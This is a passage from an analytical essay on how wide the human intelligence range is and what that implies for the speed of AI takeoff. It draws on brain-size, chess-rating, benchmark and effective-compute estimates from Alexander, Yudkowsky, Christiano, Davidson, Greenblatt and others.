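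Alexander therefore looked for a measure he had not made up, and tried brain volume. In a sample of 46 adult European-American men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimp brains range from 275 to 500. He wrote that the difference between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as between the smallest human brain and a chimp's. His figures support this only roughly. The smallest human brain is 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimp brain and 775 larger than the smallest chimp brain, so the human spread is between 58% and 82% of the gap.

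Alexander offered two reasons to think the comparison of brain volumes understates human variation. Chimps weigh less than people, so their brains are larger for their bodies than the raw volumes suggest. And most harmful mutations probably make a brain work less well without making it smaller. Both reasons are sound, but Alexander himself called volume a very weak proxy for intelligence. The man with the smallest brain in the sample may well have been smarter than the man with the largest.

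Learning speed is a more direct comparison. In an experiment from the 1960s, animals and people learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The gap between the children and the best learners (622 trials) was almost as large as the gap between the monkeys and the children (710 trials). This looks like good support for a wide human range, although it is a single old experiment and young children are a poor substitute for less able adults.

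### The choice of scale

The same results look quite different if we count problems learned per thousand trials. The monkeys score 0.68, the children 1.32 and the best learners 7.25. The gap between the children and the best learners is now about nine times the gap between the monkeys and the children, whereas before it was slightly smaller. Neither way of counting is obviously the right one.

Alexander ran into this problem with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). He said he did not know which to use. Another problem with the quotient, which one reader pointed out, is that dolphins score about 4, well above chimps.

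Alexander's analogy with whales also depends on whether one compares sizes by difference or by ratio. He wrote that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, and suggested that humans might be to brainpower what whales are to size. His claim is true of the absolute difference, but by ratio the two whales are nearly the same size, while the elephant is many trillions of times as large as the bacterium.

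Even with Elo ratings, where a difference has a definite meaning, people can disagree about how to compare two differences. Take a hopeless chess player with a rating of 0, an ordinary one with 1,000 and a champion with 2,850. In rating points, the gap between the champion and the ordinary player is 1.85 times the gap between the ordinary player and the hopeless one. But in games against each other, the ordinary player should score about 316 times as many points as the hopeless one, and the champion about 42,000 times as many as the ordinary player. By that measure, the upper gap seems 133 times as large as the lower one.

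Rating points are the better choice for a chart like Yudkowsky's, because distances along a line have to add up. Two equal steps in rating points make a step twice as long, whereas the ratios multiply. The ratios also lead to an absurd result here. They make the champion's lead over the ordinary player 133 times as large as the ordinary player's lead over the hopeless one, although the larger lead is less than 2,000 rating points and the smaller is 1,000.

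Even so, equal gaps in Elo are equal only in the odds of winning they predict. Outside games, there is even less agreement on what counts as an equal step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 719. If minutes are the natural unit of capability, that upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, whereas counting in doublings makes it 1.3 more after a long series of others.

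The scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores has a similar weakness. It puts the domain expert midway between the average human and the top performer, but that placement depends partly on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the three in the same order but change the distances between them. Temperature once had this problem too, because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates. Physicists solved it with a theory of heat, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

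The time a machine takes to cross the human range does not depend on how one stretches the scale, since a chess program passes the beginner and the champion on the same dates regardless. But the claim that the human range is wide compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimp does depend on the scale, and Alexander needs that claim to explain the long crossings. His zoological IQ cannot establish it, because he chose the spacing so that steady progress would reproduce the slow crossings. Its unit is in effect a year of AI research, so a wide human range on this scale means only that machines took a long time to cross it.

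## What does the width imply for the speed of takeoff?

Alexander ended his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay with good news and bad news. The good news is that if the human range is enormous, AI that improves at a steady pace will need a long time to cross it in areas such as common sense, scientific planning and politics, as it did in chess. The bad news is that if evolution made humans so much smarter than chimps in so short a time, intelligence is probably easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level.

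He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but can then be made much bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that AI in 2017 did not look like that, because every better chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work. He thought AI might start to behave that way after some critical mass, or that the whole idea might be wrong.

We can't infer how fast takeoff will be from the width of the human range alone. In Bostrom's equation, crossing time is distance × recalcitrance / optimization power. A wide range increases the distance, while easy scaling lowers the recalcitrance. If the range is ten times as wide as Yudkowsky supposed but every part of it is ten times as easy to cross, the crossing takes exactly as long as he expected.

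To show that intelligence could have so much room to grow, Alexander cited the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations (SDs) above average. A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, and each adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. The average total is zero and the SD is the square root of 10,000, or 100 points. Someone with every favourable variant would have 10,000 points, which is 100 SDs above average. Such a person is as unlikely to appear by chance as 10,000 coin tosses all coming up heads. The weak point is the assumption that the variants would keep adding up in the same way far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

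The argument from evolution has a problem too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that evolution was not selecting chimps for skills like engineering. Those skills could improve very quickly once selection favoured them, because even the easy improvements remained. AI developers already work directly on the abilities they want, so fewer easy improvements probably remain for them.

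Language models have since turned out to be a little like the bomb, in that developers can improve them by adding computation and data. But on many tests, the score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the computation grows tenfold. If a bomb scaled that way, each tenfold increase in hydrogen would add the same number of megatons.

### The exchange of 2025

In 2025 someone on X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the crossing was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

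Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started a longer discussion of this reply. He had thought the chart was the most obvious case where Yudkowsky and his colleagues were wrong about AI, and he wanted to know how the admission affected Yudkowsky's other views. Adam Scholl objected that the chart was about how much room there is above Einstein, which recent AI progress does not contradict. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then said Shlegeris had nothing to take back, because the admission was about the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". Scholl may be right about the 2008 essay, but Yudkowsky still conceded the claim about speed.

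Describing the five-year crossing as 7% of the history of AI research makes it sound shorter than it is in practice. If the research had begun only 25 years ago, the same five years would be 20% of its history, but a government would have just as much time to react.

Some participants thought that a few years was still fast. One said that even with another ten years and two major theoretical breakthroughs, the crossing would look almost vertical on a chart of AI history. Others answered that people had meant something much faster. Five years is slow by the definition of "fast" that Yudkowsky used in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which was weeks or hours. It is also slow by Alexander's earlier description of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

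Another participant tried to explain the slow crossing without giving up the design claim. Performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. If adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence, machines that rely on knowledge will cross the human range slowly, even if a small change in the brain separates the idiot from the genius.

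Someone pointed out in reply that nobody has tried very hard to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play millions against itself. Game programs' networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. So the comparison doesn't show that AI is bad at learning in general. But if the knowledge theory is right, AI that learned as efficiently as people could cross the rest of the human range much faster than the record suggests.

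### Did progress slow down at the human level?

The discussion also produced a theory based on the fact that language models learn by imitating human writing. Developers can easily collect a huge amount of ordinary writing from the internet, but not nearly as much writing by geniuses. On this theory, a model goes from random settings to roughly human ability in one training run of a few months, and progress then becomes much slower because each step needs new research.

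The record supports only half of this. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and the best model fifteen months later scored 130, which does look slow. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, reaching 162 in June 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

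Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires a way to check answers, but not writing by geniuses to imitate. So the theory is probably right that imitation brought models to a roughly human level and that going further took a new method. But the theory is wrong that progress then had to be slow, since models have improved faster in the upper half of the human range than they did just after GPT-4.

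The speed-up may be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index.

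Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete has also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's newer estimates, puts recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It also predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers cannot keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning once it makes up a large part of their budget.

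A single strong model can make such trends look very different. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.9 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later.

### Christiano's definition

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition does not refer to the human range. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected very powerful AI to transform the economy some years before incredibly powerful AI arrived, so people would see the incredibly powerful AI coming.

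The same events can be slow by one definition and fast by the other. Suppose AI takes six years to get from the village idiot to Einstein while the economy hardly speeds up, and output then doubles in one year. Yudkowsky's older forecasts of days or weeks would have been far too short, but this would still be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. One participant in the 2025 discussion made this point about forecasts that put the decisive events within a few years. Takeoff has not begun by Christiano's measure, so the slow crossing of the human range does not yet prove his side right.

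### The width in effective compute

Forecasters have tried to quantify the width of the human range, usually in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computation counts double.

In 2023 Alexander reviewed a model of this kind, by Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy, on Astral Codex Ten. Davidson wanted to know how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every job than one that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value. The largest models had taken about 10^24 operations to train. An earlier estimate put human-level AI at 10^35, with an uncertainty of about ten orders of magnitude. Davidson thought AI was still some way from doing 20% of jobs, so he set the largest plausible gap at nine orders of magnitude.

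Davidson based the smallest plausible gap on an argument close to Yudkowsky's. A person of low ability can perhaps do 20% of jobs, and judging by brain size and number of neurons, such a person is less than one tenfold step below a very able one. Davidson did not rely on this argument alone, because AI could already do things that such a person cannot, such as write a coherent essay. He settled on a range of one to nine steps, with the most weight near four. In his median scenario, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman.

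Alexander had previously called such forecasts "slow takeoff", but he now agreed with Davidson that the name was misleading. He compared AI progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. The review returned to the question of takeoff speed but did not revisit the puzzle of why the human range had taken so long to cross, or the explanations he had weighed in 2017.

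Ryan Greenblatt made a more direct estimate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He guessed that every tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by about 1.2 SDs of the ability of people within a profession. Developers could also run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million professional is about 4.75 SDs above the average one. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SDs, crossing that distance takes almost exactly four such increases. Greenblatt put recent growth in effective compute at about fifteenfold a year, or 1.2 tenfold increases, so the crossing would take about 3.3 years. His evidence pointed to quite different values for the gain per tenfold increase, and the table shows what each would imply.

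| Evidence | SDs per tenfold step | Steps for 4.75 SDs | Years at recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | about 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo | 2 to 4 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1 to 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 2 |

The brain-size estimate is the least convincing. People whose brains are one SD larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Multiplying volume by ten takes about twenty such increases, which gives 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs. Greenblatt lowered this estimate for several reasons. One is that good health may both enlarge a brain and make it work better. The calculation also assumes that a pattern found among ordinary people holds for a brain ten times the normal size.

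Greenblatt gave more weight to the exams, but the gains on those also vary a lot. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on one test and by 1.9 SD on another. He said his guess had "huge error bars", and he applied it to the period after AI has taken over AI research, when he expected returns to be higher than now. Even so, most of the estimates match the record in that the crossing takes years, and none is close to the single day in Alexander's example.

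### When AI speeds up AI research

All these crossing times depend on progress continuing at about the present rate. That was a reasonable assumption in chess, because a program that could beat Kasparov couldn't help write the next one. But AI that can write code and design experiments could speed up the development of its successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the possible result as a runaway loop, in which each generation of AI produces a better one more quickly.

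Alexander's zoological IQ shows how much the assumption about pace matters. At a constant four points a year, AI takes 37.5 years to get from the village idiot's 50 points to Einstein's 200. If the pace is instead proportional to the AI's score, starting at four points a year, the crossing takes about 17 years, and by the end AI is gaining 16 points a year. The next 150 points take only seven years, so a long crossing can come just before much faster progress.

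How soon the acceleration becomes noticeable depends on what AI still cannot do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses Amdahl's law: if AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and humans do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Research would go 1.25 times as fast with 20% of the work automated, 10 times as fast with 90%, and 100 times as fast with 99%. AI could therefore spend years within the human range with little effect on the pace of research, until it takes over the last few tasks.

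However fast AI researchers work, they still have to wait for experiments. The Astral Codex Ten review gives an example in which doubling the quality of AI software takes four million years of human research by the time AI matches people. A company that can run 100 million AI researchers could do that much research in about two weeks. But if most of those researchers are waiting for a training run to finish, or for a factory to make more chips, the doubling will take much longer. When Alexander changed the assumptions in Davidson's model, most changes moved the dates but still led to explosive progress, though the "conservative" settings did not.

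AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, in virtually every kind of mental work. A wider human range therefore means that AI has further to go to count as superintelligent.

The model emphasizes research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. To estimate how fast AI will gain this skill, the forecasters looked at how fast it had crossed the human range on other measures. If AI crossed those ranges slowly, the model predicts a slower takeoff. Better taste speeds up research, but new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

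Suppose that research speed first doubles in one year. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the total time is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, which never exceeds about 3.3 years however many doublings there are. Progress would keep accelerating until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, research still speeds up, but more and more gradually. When taste alone improves, this ratio is 1.2 in the model's median case and below 1 in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding can still make takeoff fast when taste alone would not. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results by judgement and gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years.

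Greenblatt expected a faster change. His median guess was six tenfold increases in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if a company goes as fast as it can. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, AI would gain 7.2 SDs that year. A gain equal to the distance from the average person to one in a million would take about eight months instead of 3.3 years. AI would start the year slightly below the best human researchers and finish about 6 SDs above them.

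There are signs that the loop has begun. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and in a July 2026 note for METR Thomas Kwa argued that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR's estimate was subjective, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
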